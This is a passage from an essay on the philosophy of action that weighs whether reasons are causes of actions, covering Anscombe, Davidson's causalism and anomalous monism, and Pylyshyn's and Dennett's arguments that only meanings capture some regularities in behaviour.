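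Her best-known example is a man who is moving his arm up and down. We can ask why he is doing this, and then ask why again after each answer. He is moving his arm to operate a pump, operating the pump to send water into a house, and sending the water, which is poisoned, to kill the people who live there. He wants to kill them to bring about world peace. Each answer describes the same activity in wider terms, and together they set out an order of means and ends. They do not describe a chain of events inside the man that led up to his pumping.

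Anscombe also thought that people know without observation what they are intentionally doing. A passer-by has to look to see that the man is pumping, but the man himself does not. She illustrates this *practical knowledge* with a shopper who carries a list and a detective who follows him, writing down whatever he buys. If the detective's notes do not match the basket, the notes are wrong, but if the shopper's list does not match it because he picked up the wrong thing, the mistake is in what he did.

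Anscombe called practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she borrowed from Thomas Aquinas. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, it is a *formal* cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is. The man's understanding of what he is doing makes his movements on the ladder an attempt to get his hat rather than exercise. An *efficient* cause, by contrast, brings something about, as a spark brings about an explosion. Scholars still disagree about whether Anscombe thought practical knowledge was also an efficient cause.

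Davidson doubted that people always have this knowledge. Someone pressing hard on a pad to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he has made it intentionally. A larger limitation here is that Anscombe's account is mostly about what makes something an intentional action of a certain kind. The man's understanding could both make his climb an attempt to get the hat and help cause it. So someone could accept nearly everything she says about "Why?" and still think that reasons are causes.

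### Rules and interpretations

The British philosopher Peter Winch extended the argument from single actions to whole societies in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). One of his examples is that a man can vote only if he lives somewhere with the right political institutions and has some idea of what they are for. In a society ruled by a hereditary patriarch, someone might make the same marks on paper, but he would not be voting for a government. Wittgenstein had made the same point about chess, which nobody could intend to play if the game did not exist. Similarly, a person cannot sign a cheque where there are no banks, whatever goes on in her brain.

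Winch concluded from such cases that historical explanation is "the tracing of internal relations" (quoted in Sandis) rather than applying generalisations to instances. An internal relation holds because of what the related things are, as between a question and its answer. For example, to explain why a medieval knight treated his lady as he did, a historian has to grasp the ideas of courtly love that made his gestures what they were.

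This is a convincing account of how to describe people's behaviour, and it adds to Skinner's difficulties, since he wanted to describe behaviour in purely physical terms. But it does not show that causes are irrelevant. Goals in football exist only because rules define them, yet a defender's slip can still cause one.

Charles Taylor gave a further reason for treating the study of people as special. In his 1971 essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, he compares it to reading an obscure text. An interpreter starts with a text, or something like one, that is confused or seemingly contradictory, and tries to bring out an underlying coherence. Taylor thinks explaining behaviour is like this because actions have meaning for the people who perform them.

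Unlike a poem, which stays the same when a critic understands it, a person may change when he comes to understand himself. *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* describes man as a "self-interpreting animal", because what things mean to him depends on how he interprets them. If a man decides that what he had taken for annoyance with his brother is really envy, he has partly changed the feeling he was trying to describe. Taylor concludes that being wrong about oneself is not only a failure to match a fact but can also be a kind of self-delusion or bad faith.

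If Taylor is right, a social scientist cannot collect the facts about people first and add their interpretations later. But his point also gives some support to the view he opposed. If the man who recognises his envy rings his brother to apologise, it is natural to say that his new understanding led him to do it.

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) had held that explanations of social action must address both meaning and cause. His posthumous *Economy and Society* defined sociology as a science that interprets social action and thereby explains its course causally. He asked that an account be *adequate at the level of meaning*, so that the parts of the conduct fit together intelligibly, and also *causally adequate*, so that experience gives us grounds to expect such conduct to go as described. One of his examples is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. It makes sense that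 people with two coins of equal face value would spend the one with less silver and keep the other, but that alone does not show that they do, so Weber also wanted evidence. A statistical regularity that nobody could make sense of would not have met his standard either.

Winch objected that a wrong interpretation calls for a better interpretation, since knowing how often each Chinese word occurs would not enable someone to understand Chinese. He is right, and an anthropologist cannot learn what a rite is by counting how often people perform it. But Weber's demand also addresses a different problem. Wanting his hat and wanting to clear his gutters would explain the man's climb equally well, so we cannot show that an explanation is right just by showing that it makes sense.

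### Present-day defenders

The view that reasons are not causes still has defenders. *kinds of action explanation* (2026) argues that most of what is valuable in psychological explanation is non-causal, and that people often present these non-causal explanations as causal. Defenders today usually start from Davidson's question of what besides causation could make one of a person's several reasons the one she acted on.

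Some philosophers explain actions by purposes instead of causes. On the American philosopher Scott Sehon's *teleological* account, we explain why Joan went to the kitchen by citing her goal, a glass of wine, and not an earlier state that caused her to go. He thinks we identify the right goal by asking what she would have done in other circumstances and which goal makes the most sense of that behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of such a test, in which Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even had it tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, she ate it for her health. Causalists use similar tests, but defenders of the teleological account hold that what Mary would have done depends on her purposes and not on causes.

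Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, objects that many actions have no further goal. He waves at a friend because the friend waved at him, and he comforts a child who has fallen off her bicycle because she needs comforting. Tests like Mary's also have trouble with backup reasons. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, describes a shopper who goes to the supermarket for discounted avocados. He is also running out of yogurt but doesn't think of it. Without the discount, he might have thought of the yogurt and gone to the same shop, but he went for the avocados.

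Wittgenstein looked for a person's reasons in the wider pattern of their life. He imagined walking by a river with a student who stretches out an arm and knocks him into the water. The student might have been pointing at something, or might have unconsciously hated him. If a church steeple was in view, the student had never been unfriendly, and people knew him to be truthful, Wittgenstein would accept that he was pointing. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, argues that this approach can explain both how we find out someone's reason and what makes it her reason, namely that it best makes sense of the overall pattern of what she says and does.

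Queloz reports a good reply from the philosopher William Child. A birdwatcher can tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and length, without thinking about causes, even though the two songs have different causes. In the same way, the neighbour may use the pattern of the man's life to find out which of his desires caused him to climb the ladder. Queloz answers that this shows only that causes *could* underlie the distinction, whereas Davidson needed to show that they must.

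### The coincidence objection

Capraru grants that opponents of causalism have met Davidson's challenge, but raises another. People very often do what they have reason to do. We should expect this if reasons help to cause actions, but if they do not, it seems an extraordinary coincidence that a man who wants his hat and believes it is on the roof should soon climb a ladder.

One response is that the match between people's reasons and their actions needs no explanation. The philosopher George Wilson calls it a fundamental fact about agents that someone with no objective in view will not even try to act. Capraru replies that this leaves out the other half of the match, that people with strong reasons usually act on them. Human rationality also does not look fundamental. Capraru imagines someone who has slept badly and eats a whole meringue pie that he meant to share with his guests, then behaves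 sensibly again after a good night's sleep. Stoutland reports that Sehon accepts the success of common-sense psychology as a "brute, irreducible fact", but admits that a theory that could explain it would be better, other things being equal.

Some philosophers, Malcolm among them, hold that principles connecting wants with actions are true a priori, meaning we can know them without evidence. This might explain why we would not say that a man wants his hat if he never does anything to get it when he easily could, but it would not explain why so many human bodies keep moving in ways that fit descriptions of people acting on their wants.

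Another response is that interpreters create the match. Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro hold that to give a reason for an action is to describe it in a way that makes sense of it. Capraru reads them as saying that the reason that explains an action is simply the one that makes most sense of it, which would explain why reasons and actions fit. But people also do things for bad reasons, as when they procrastinate or drink too much, and this account could make them look more sensible than they are. It also doesn't easily explain prediction. The neighbour who sees the hat land on the roof can predict, before the man has moved, that he will fetch a ladder, even though there is no action yet to make sense of.

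Capraru concedes that the match between reasons and actions would not be a coincidence if a common cause in the brain produced first the reasons and then the matching actions. Until someone finds such a cause, the simpler explanation is that the reasons are among the causes. Capraru intends this argument to shift the burden of proof, not to refute the opposing view conclusively. It counts heavily against anyone who says that the man's wanting his hat did not help cause the climb. It has little force against someone who says only that giving reasons is a different activity from giving causes, and leaves open whether reasons are also causes.

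### Queloz's proposal

Queloz thinks the two sides can agree if they separate the claim that reasons are causes from the claim that explanations by reasons are causal explanations. Alvarez (2013) also distinguishes these claims in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*. In her example, someone waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. The gardener has to know this fact to act on it, but her reason is the fact, not her knowing it. If that is right, a reason is not an event or state in her head, and is a poor candidate for what moved her arm.

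Queloz accepts that reasons are not causes, because he takes them to be what people believe or want. But he finds it hard to deny that "he wanted his hat" explains why something happened, and he doubts that such an explanation could be wholly non-causal. He therefore distinguishes narrow causal explanations from wide ones. A narrow one names the event that was the cause, or points to it more or less directly. A wide one may mention only a feature of the situation that was relevant because it was associated with the cause. If someone strikes a glass and it breaks, the blow was the cause, but "it broke because it was fragile" is also a causal explanation in the wide sense, since it helps us understand why the blow broke the glass.

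On this proposal, noticing the hat on the roof was an event that caused the man to climb the ladder. He wanted the hat and believed he needed a ladder, which explains why noticing it had that effect. His reason, that the hat is on the roof, was not itself a cause. Stoutland reaches a similar position. He once denied that explanations by reasons are causal, because they do not depend on strict laws, but later came to think that explanations by law are only one kind of causal explanation.

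This removes much of the disagreement and answers Capraru, because a man's beliefs and wants now help to explain why he responds to events as he does. But it does not settle whether meaning makes a difference. A glass is fragile because of how its molecules are bonded, and a physicist could explain why it broke by citing the bonds, without calling the glass fragile. The physiologist may likewise be able to explain the man's climb without mentioning his beliefs. Queloz says the neighbour and the physiologist pick out different features because they have different interests. That is surely true, but a sceptic can still ask whether the feature that interests the neighbour contributes anything to the climb beyond what the neurons do.

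## The view that reasons explain actions because they cause them

Davidson argued for causalism in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a paper for a 1963 meeting of the American Philosophical Association. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, trace the paper to his student Daniel Bennett, who had spent a year in England with Anscombe and came back to write a dissertation on action. While thinking about the dissertation, Davidson decided that the philosophers in England had drawn the wrong conclusion. His *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints the paper with later essays in which he extended it and took some of it back.

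### Primary reasons

Davidson thought that whenever someone acts for a reason, they have a *primary reason*, which is a pair of mental states. The first is a *pro attitude* towards actions of some kind, which can be a want, a moral principle, a taste, a social convention or a passing whim. The agent need not think the action worthwhile. A man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never believe it is a good idea, even when he gives in. The second is the agent's belief that his action is of that kind. The man on the ladder favours actions that would get his hat back, and he believes that climbing the ladder is one of them.

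His want is more general than his climb. The climb starts at a particular moment and with a particular foot, but countless other climbs would have satisfied the want equally well.

A primary reason justifies an action in the weak sense, which Davidson called "somewhat anaemic", that from the agent's point of view there was something to be said for the action. Anscombe and Melden could have agreed with most of this, but Davidson added that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

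One objection is that wants and beliefs are lasting states, while a cause should be an event. The man in the garden, for example, may have been fond of his hat for ten years. Davidson replies that we often cite states as causes, such as a structural defect that made a bridge collapse, though some event must also have set off the collapse. With actions, the event is often easy to find. Melden's driver notices his turn coming up, and the man in the garden sees his hat land on the tiles. Sometimes nobody can say why a person acted just when he did, but engineers often can't say why a bridge collapsed just when it did either.

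### Acting on one of two reasons

Davidson's main argument is that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. In one of his examples, a poisoner wants to save a man named Charles from pain and also wants him out of the way, and she believes that the poison will do both. Each want, together with this belief, gives her a primary reason in the sense just described. But if she acts only from pity, "she did it because she wanted him out of the way" is false, even though she wanted this and poisoned him.

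According to Davidson, the explanation that she poisoned him to get rid of him is false because only her pity caused her to do it. The difference between the two wants cannot be that one justifies the poisoning and the other does not, since both count in favour of it from her point of view. A fuller description of what she is doing does not distinguish them either, because the poisoning will both end his pain and get rid of him.

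He makes the same criticism of Melden's example of the driver. Suppose the driver is nearing a turn, knows he ought to signal, knows how to, and raises his arm. All of this could be true even if he was only waving to a friend. These facts show that he had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason.

This is an argument by elimination. According to Speaks (2004) in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson's main ground for the causal claim is that there is no real alternative. His opponents have since offered several, including the patterns and counterfactual tests of the last section. Queloz describes another, in which someone's reason for acting is the one that weighed most with her when she deliberated. But people sometimes act against their own judgement. The poisoner might think pity a much better reason and still act from the wish to be rid of Charles.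 Davidson allowed for this in an essay on weakness of will, where he held that the causally strongest reason need not be the one the agent thinks best.

Queloz can reply that a reason's weight depends on what the agent treats as a reason in practice, and not only on what goes through her mind. But it is hard to say what treating something as a reason in practice is, if not being moved by it. The poisoner might also sincerely but wrongly say that she acted from pity, which suggests that there is a fact about her motive independent of her account of it. A causal fact is a natural candidate, though the argument does not prove that it is the only one.

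Even if Davidson is right, the example does not show that meaning helps cause actions. The poisoner has two wants, and presumably a different physical state carries each one. If one state led to the poisoning and the other did not, that is enough to tell the cases apart, whatever part the states' meaning played.

### The climber who lets go

In a footnote to the 1963 paper, Davidson warned that his two conditions might not be enough for acting on a reason. Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", he gave an example that shows they are not. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to rid himself of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do so by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls.

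The climber has a pro attitude and a matching belief, and together they cause the movement they would justify. Yet he does not let go intentionally, and perhaps he does not *do* anything at all. So a reason can cause a movement that fits it without being the agent's reason for making it. Philosophers call such a case a *deviant causal chain*.

The causal chain can also go astray outside the body. In an example Davidson credits to Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted to kill the victim and caused his death, but it seems wrong to say that he killed him intentionally.

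The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed that the effect must come about in roughly the way the agent reasoned that it would. This rules out the case of the pigs, because the gunman expected a bullet to kill his victim. It does not rule out the case of the climber, who reasoned correctly that loosening his hold would rid him of the weight. The problem in his case arises earlier, between his thought and the movement of his hands. Requiring that his belief and want first produce a further want, to loosen his hold, does not help either, because that want might also unnerve him.

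Speaks describes a repair that treats the two cases separately. A *basic action* is one that a person does directly, like opening a hand, rather than by doing something else. For actions that are not basic, like killing someone with a gun, events must follow the agent's plan. For basic actions, the agent's reasons must keep guiding the movement while it is happening. The man on the ladder meets this condition because he corrects his reach for the next rung when the ladder sways, but the climber does not, because his fingers go on slipping whatever he now wants.

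This is probably the most promising repair, but "guiding" must be defined carefully. The climber's trembling may also respond to his thoughts from moment to moment, getting worse as he dwells on the drop. To exclude this, we have to require that the adjustments tend to bring about what the agent wants, which brings the content of the want into the account. A sceptic could still say that the brain compares two internal signals and reduces the difference between them, as a thermostat does, and that what the signals mean is irrelevant to how this works.

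Davidson did not think anyone could complete the definition of intentional action. The attitudes have to cause the action "in the right way", perhaps through a process of reasoning, and he saw no way to spell this out without notions such as good evidence, which go beyond belief, desire and cause. In "Intending" (1978) he called the result "incomplete and unsatisfactory", but he still thought it worth having because it explains intentional action without mysterious acts of will.

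Some causalists leave it to science to find out how a reason must cause an action for the agent to be acting on that reason. Seeing a tree likewise requires that the tree cause one's experience in the right way, and physiologists can find out what that way is. But Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. The worry is fair, since Davidson had complained that their "because" was obscure. Still, he has identified a condition that may be necessary for acting on a reason, which is that the reason causes the action, even if he cannot say what else is needed.

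Davidson also had a more general reason to expect every repair to fail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* explains, a complete repair would state that whenever someone has certain beliefs and wants, and certain further conditions hold, a certain movement follows. That would be an exact law linking the mental and the physical, and Davidson thought no such law was possible.

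### Anomalous monism

If there are no such laws, it may seem that reasons cannot be causes, since many philosophers since Hume have thought that causes fall under laws. Davidson answered in 1963 that a law can cover two events without using the words we use to describe them. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of the *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*. Then the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but we should not look for a law that relates events by page number. Even the words "hurricane" and "catastrophe" would probably not appear in the laws needed for a precise forecast.

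In "Mental Events" (1970) he turned this into an argument about what mental events are. It has three premises:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or the reverse. If someone sank the *Bismarck*, then perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to sink it.
2. Where one event causes another, a *strict law* covers them, meaning a law with no exceptions and no "other things being equal".
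3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

These premises are consistent, although the first two seem to imply that strict laws link mental events with physical ones. The second requires only that cause and effect have *some* descriptions that fit a strict law. Suppose the man's noticing his hat on the roof causes his foot to rise. By the second premise, a strict law covers the two events, and by the third, that law cannot describe the noticing in mental terms. Davidson thinks it must therefore be a physical law, because physics can be expected to provide a closed system of strict laws, while psychology cannot provide one, since too many things that are not mental affect the mind. So the noticing has a physical description, which by Davidson's definition makes it a physical event.

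Davidson called this view *anomalous monism*. It is monism because every mental event that causes or is caused by a physical event is itself physical, and it is anomalous because no strict laws govern mental events under their mental descriptions. Most earlier philosophers who identified the mind with the brain had expected scientists to discover that a kind of mental event, such as pain, always goes with a kind of brain event. Davidson identifies only particular mental events with particular physical events, so when two men notice a hat, their noticings might be quite different events in their brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* emphasises that his argument needs no experimental evidence, because it depends on there being no laws that link kinds of mental event to kinds of physical event.

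The second premise may be the weakest. Davidson assumed it in 1970 and tried to justify it only later. Someone who thinks that rough regularities are enough for causation has no reason to accept it, and without it the conclusion does not follow.

Davidson also weakened the conclusion later. He said that a strict law would have to describe the distribution of matter and forces across a whole region much larger than the agent, and he then claimed only that each mental event has some physical description. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this may require little, since "occurs in the Milky Way" is a physical description that applies to the thought that two and two make four.

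### Rationality and the absence of strict laws

Davidson begins his defence of the third premise with the example of length. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If our measurements seemed to show otherwise, we would suspect the ruler or decide that the sticks were not rigid, because without this principle we could not assign lengths to anything. Principles of this sort partly determine what it is to have a length.

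He thought that standards of rationality do the same for beliefs and wants. We cannot assign beliefs to a person one at a time, because each has to make sense alongside his other beliefs, his wants and his actions. If we found no coherent pattern at all, we would stop treating him as someone with beliefs. Physics has no corresponding requirement.

Suppose a neurologist finds a certain firing pattern in a thousand people who believe that their hats are on the roof. She then finds it in a man who says that his hat is in the cellar and goes down to look for it. She can insist that he believes it is on the roof only if she stops using "believes" for the state that makes sense of what people say and do. If she keeps the ordinary meaning, she has to admit an exception to the correlation. Davidson thinks she can never rule out such exceptions in advance, because any ascription of a belief remains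 open to revision as we learn more about the person.

Someone might try to make the generalisation "people who want something usually do what they think will get it" more exact by adding conditions. Davidson thought that nobody could do this using only the vocabulary of wants and beliefs, although physicists can often make a rough generalisation more exact by adding further physical conditions. He considers a similar attempt to define the belief that there is life on Mars in terms of behaviour, on which a man has this belief if he answers "Yes" to the question "Is there life on Mars?" But the man must also understand English, mean his "Yes" as an answer, and so on, and each addition brings in another mental term.

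The American philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the argument a more formal shape, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out. Let M₁ be the state of believing both that *p* and that *p* entails *q*, and let M₂ be the state of believing that *q*. Kim takes it as a principle of rationality, true of any possible believer, that whoever is in M₁ is in M₂. Now suppose that strict laws match M₁ with a brain state P₁, and M₂ with a brain state P₂:

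- M₁ → M₂ (the principle of rationality)
- P₁ ↔ M₁ and P₂ ↔ M₂ (the supposed laws)
- therefore P₁ → P₂

If there were laws matching mental states with brain states, we could derive a law about brains from a principle of rationality, and the principle from that law. But the principle is supposed to hold necessarily, while the law about brains could have been otherwise. Kim concludes that we should reject such matching laws.

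This version is tidier than Davidson's, but it has a serious flaw. The trouble could equally come from the link between one mental state and another (M₁ → M₂), since people often fail to draw even simple conclusions and Davidson denied that strict laws link mental states.

Davidson admitted that his arguments on this point did not amount to a proof. He also accepted that mental events supervene on physical ones, which is hard to reconcile with the third premise, because a full enough physical description then seems to guarantee the mental one. Davidson replied that a given mental change can go with different physical changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this only multiplies the strict laws, giving one for each physical way of having a given belief. Some of his defenders answer that such laws would be far too detailed to use. That may be true, but it suggests that Davidson has a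 better case against laws psychologists could use than against exceptionless connections in general.

### Whether meaning is left idle

If anomalous monism is true, and the man's noticing his hat is a brain event that caused his foot to rise, then a strict physical law covers both events and refers only to their physical properties. Many critics concluded that the content of his noticing was as irrelevant to its effect as the message on the wife's note is to wedging the door.

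Ted Honderich made an early form of this charge in 1982. Murray (1995), in *Is Davidson's Theory of Action Consistent?*, lists Kim and Ernest Sosa among those who followed, and describes a "small industry of criticism". The charge starts from Davidson's own premise that causation requires strict laws, so it is narrower than Kim's later exclusion argument, which threatens any view on which mental properties are distinct from physical ones.

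Davidson answered in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that causation is a relation between two events and holds however anyone describes them. If the noticing is a certain neural event, and that neural event caused the foot to rise, then the noticing caused it. There is no further fact about whether it did so *as* mental or *as* physical. Descriptions matter only when we explain an effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Properties and Causal Relevance*, the early form of the charge does not apply to a view like this, on which causes are events rather than their properties.

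Kim and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that one can agree with all this and still ask which properties of a cause mattered to its effect. They seem to be right. The note holds the door whether we call it "the wedge" or "the message about the hat", but it would also have held the door if it had been about the cat, and would not have if it had been much thinner. We can therefore say that the note's thickness mattered and its meaning did not, without denying that causation relates events.

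Davidson also argued that mental properties make a difference to what events cause because they supervene on physical properties. If two events differ mentally, they must differ physically, and physical differences affect what an event causes. But supervenience guarantees only *some* physical difference, and the effect in question may not depend on that difference. Two notes in the same language with different messages must have different marks, which will reflect light differently, but both notes may hold a door open equally well.

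Given anomalous monism, Davidson's reply establishes that the noticing was a cause, but not that its content helps to explain the climb causally. He says that a mental description explains an action by showing why it seemed reasonable to the agent, and that the event it describes is also a cause. But someone could accept both points and still deny that explanations by reasons are causal explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanatory Epiphenomenalism* raises this possibility, and Neil Campbell has argued that it is the best way to understand anomalous monism. On his reading, reasons are causes, but giving someone's reason explains the action non-causally. Accepting this reading would mean giving up the thesis Davidson set out to defend in 1963.

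The newspaper example shows why mentioning a cause is not enough to explain an event. "The event on page 5 caused the event on page 13" is true, but it does not help anyone understand the catastrophe. Davidson needs to say why "he wanted his hat" explains an action better than a page number explains a catastrophe. He can point out that people who want things generally do what they think will get them, while nothing in general follows from an event's appearing on page 5. In "Mental Events" he says that such rough generalisations support particular causal claims by giving us good reason to believe that a precise law covers the case.

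That is a real difference, but it makes the generalisation about wants only a sign that some physical law applies, as a falling barometer is a sign of low pressure. A critic can accept this and still think that the content of the want has no effect on what the man does. To answer the critic, a causalist has to show that the generalisation about wants also identifies something that the man's behaviour depends on and that a list of the physical laws would leave out.

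## The view that only meanings capture some regularities in behaviour

Davidson's critics wanted to know what a generalisation about wants and actions adds to the physical laws. The Canadian psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that it adds a regularity nobody can state in physical terms. In their view, a physiologist could explain every step people take up a ladder and still be unable to say what people who go after their hats have in common.

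### Pylyshyn's poster

A psychologist who needs volunteers puts up a poster offering money or course credit to anyone who comes to a certain room at a certain time to take part in an experiment. Pylyshyn points out in *What is Cognitive Science?* that behaviourists recruited people this way too, although they denied needing meanings to predict what people would do.

The typeface, layout and exact wording of a poster recruiting volunteers hardly matter. "Volunteers paid £10, Room 4, Tuesday at 2" and "Earn ten pounds on Tuesday! Come to Room 4 at two o'clock" would both bring people in. But changing the 4 to a 5 would send everyone to the wrong room. The posters that bring people to Room 4 are the ones that mean the same thing, or at least lead readers to the same belief. There could be infinitely many such posters, and Pylyshyn argues that no physical description covers what they share.

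The things that would keep people away are just as varied. Pylyshyn told a lecture audience that they were there because they believed there would be a talk in that room at that time. They would not have come if they had heard that the speaker had not arrived, that the announcement was a practical joke, or that there was a bomb scare. These messages have little in common except that each would give someone who wanted to hear the talk a reason to stay away. To predict their effect, we have to know what people would infer from them.

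This argument is about stimuli, and it is less secure if we consider what happens in the readers' brains. Perhaps all the posters put people into the same kind of brain state, and a neuroscientist could state the regularity in terms of that state. One of Pylyshyn's own examples seems to work this way. Yellow and red light mix to make light that looks orange, whether the yellow is a single wavelength of about 580 nanometres or a mixture of 530 and 650. He concludes that the rule is about how the lights look. But the two yellows look alike because they excite the colour receptors in the eye in the same way, and a physiologist can explain that without mentioning looks.

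Nobody has found anything comparable for the belief that there is money to be had in Room 4. There may be nothing to find, since people with different brains can share a belief, but Pylyshyn's examples do not rule out that something comparable exists.

### Questions about a calculator

Pylyshyn also has to explain how a physical thing could respond to meanings. He answers that brains and computers store what they represent in physical codes and that, as in Stich's theory, the form of the codes determines what happens next.

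Unlike Stich, he also keeps meaning. He thinks we can explain an intelligent system at three levels: the *physical* level, the *symbolic* or syntactic level, and the *semantic* level, which concerns what the symbols represent. He illustrates them with a calculator. If it prints faint and broken numerals, we need a physical explanation, such as a worn part. If it takes longer to find the logarithms of large numbers than of small ones, but adds both equally fast, we need to know what procedures it follows, and the same explanation could apply to a machine made of different materials. If it is especially quick with the logarithm of 1, perhaps its designers stored that answer in advance.

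Someone might also ask why the calculator prints a number's square root when we enter the number and press the √ key. Part of the answer is that it follows a procedure for manipulating symbols. But to show that the procedure gives square roots, a mathematician has to treat the symbols as standing for numbers and prove that the outputs match the square root function.

The levels are not always easy to separate. A calculator's last digit may be off by one because its registers, the places where it stores numbers, hold a limited number of digits. Pylyshyn puts this explanation somewhere between the symbolic level and the physical. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, considers such three-level schemes promising in some ways but misleading.

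The calculator example also gives only limited support to the view that meaning matters to behaviour. We need to mention numbers to explain why the calculator's output is *correct*, but it would print the same shapes if nobody had ever used them to stand for numbers.

Another of Pylyshyn's examples supports his view better. A box of unknown purpose emits electrical pulses. A double pulse usually comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer pattern. Nobody could explain this from the wiring alone, because the box is sending English words in Morse code. A single pulse stands for *e*, a double pulse for *i*, and the longer pattern for *c*, so the regularity is the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". If someone used the box to send French or German words, the regularity would disappear without any change to the wiring.

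Pylyshyn's general test is whether new information is enough to change a pattern of behaviour. If it is, he thinks the pattern depends on what the system represents and not on its fixed construction. The behaviour of the man on the ladder passes this test, because a shout that the hat has blown into a hedge is enough to bring him down. But Stich could accept this result, since spelling is a matter of form and a syntactic theory also allows inputs to change what a system does.

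### Dennett's two black boxes

In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) tells a fable about a regularity that seems to have no usable syntactic explanation. The fable began as an impromptu response to a talk by Kim.

A long copper wire connects two large boxes, A and B. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Scientists notice that the red light flashes whenever they press *a*, and the green light whenever they press *b*. They try this a few billion times under all sorts of conditions and find no exceptions. The amber light never seems to flash. When they cut the wire, pressing the buttons has no effect, so they conclude that the causation passes through it.

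The scientists expect a simple signal in the wire, such as a low voltage for *a* and a high voltage for *b*. Instead, each press sends a string of 10,000 bits, and the string is different every time, even when they press the same button. The strings that turn on the red light must have something in common, and the scientists set out to discover what it is.

Box B contains an ordinary computer with a huge program and database. The scientists can follow any string through a few billion operations, and none of the steps is mysterious. At the end, the computer puts out a 1, which turns on the red light, or a 0, which turns on the green. If they send the same string again, they get the same light, but the steps in between vary a little because the program keeps a copy of every string it receives.

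Next the scientists disconnect box A and send box B altered versions of A's strings. The amber light flashes almost every time, even if they have changed only one bit. Nearly all random strings also turn on the amber light. Red strings and green strings are therefore extremely rare among the possible strings, yet box A sends nothing else. The scientists still cannot tell which light a new string will turn on without running it through box B or working through B's program by hand. Some of them start to call redness an "emergent" property that nobody could predict even in principle, though the program is deterministic and they can predict each case by tracing it.

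Box A turns out to contain a different make of computer running a different program. Whenever someone presses a button, the program reads a very fast clock, and the time determines which routines it runs, so it almost never sends the same string twice. The scientists also finally find some exceptions. About once in a billion presses, *a* produces a green string or *b* a red one.

Then Al and Bo, the two programmers who built the boxes, explain how they work. Each had spent years on an *expert system*, a database of truths about everything from baseball to biology, with a program for deducing more. When someone presses button *a*, Al's system in box A picks something it has stored or deduced as true, translates it into English, and sends it in ASCII, a standard code for turning letters into bits. Bo's system in box B translates the sentence into its own language, Swedish Lisp, and checks it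 against its own database. If the sentence is true according to that database, the red light flashes. Button *b* makes box A send something that its database counts as false. Bo's database normally counts it as false too, and the green light flashes. The amber light is for strings that are not well-formed English, which is why the scientists' tampering nearly always turned it on.

After that, anyone can write red strings. "Houses are bigger than peanuts" and "Whales don't fly" are red, while "New York is the capital of Spain" is green. Al and Bo presumably disagreed about a few things or made some mistakes, which would explain the rare exceptions.

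### Objections to the solution

Some philosophers in the fable object that redness is not really truth, because some true English sentences are much too long for the wire, and because some of what Al and Bo put into their databases later turned out to be false. They suggest that a red string is a fairly short English sentence, in ASCII, that box B "believes", where nearly everything B "believes" is true. Others find counterexamples to this as well. Al and Bo reply that nobody has a better description, and that the mystery has gone.

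The correction matters more than Al and Bo admit. If Bo had typed in the wrong capital of Australia, the red light would flash for the wrong city and the green light for Canberra. So on any particular occasion, the light depends on whether the sentence agrees with B's database, not on whether it is true. Truth helps explain why the two boxes agree. Al and Bo worked separately, on different machines and in different languages, and their databases match mostly because both men were trying to describe the same world.

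Another group of philosophers say that the regularity helps us predict what box B will do but is not causal. The fable's answer is that pressing *a* causes the red light to flash just as surely as turning a key starts a car. Everyone would have called the link causal if the wire had carried one pulse for *a* and two for *b*. The actual mechanism is more roundabout, but the scientists can trace an ordinary causal path through it every time. This is a good defence of the claim that pressing the button causes the flash, but it does not show that the string turns on the light because of what it means.

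The most interesting objection is that redness is really a very complicated syntactic property and only appears to involve meaning. Dennett accepts that some syntactic description probably covers all the red strings, since he calls both boxes *syntactic engines*, machines that respond only to the form of their symbols. But he says the description would be "utterly inscrutable", and that no one could use it to explain what red strings have in common or to make new ones, as any child who knows the secret can.

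One short description of red strings does avoid mentioning meaning: they are the strings that make box B put out a 1. This is true, but it identifies the strings only by their effect, so it does little to explain the flash, just as "the cause of the fire" does little to explain a fire. It also doesn't help us understand box A, which produces red strings without access to B's program.

Some philosophers in the fable also find a string that is a problem for the syntactic description. It is an English sentence that means roughly that nobody has sent this very sentence to box B more than a hundred times. Box B flashes red the first hundred times it receives the string and green after that, although the string's form never changes. So no property of the strings alone, however complicated, can determine when the box flashes red. A purely syntactic account must also describe the contents of B's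 memory, which is possible in principle but makes the description even longer.

Al and Bo then ask whether their critics would say the same if they had been hiding in the boxes, reading the sentences and switching on the lights by hand. Most people would agree that Bo turned on the red light because he thought the sentence was true. But Dennett thinks Bo's brain is a syntactic engine too, so some inscrutable syntactic property must also cover the strings he responds to. If the existence of such a property shows that meaning has no role in the boxes, it also shows that meaning has no role in what Bo does.

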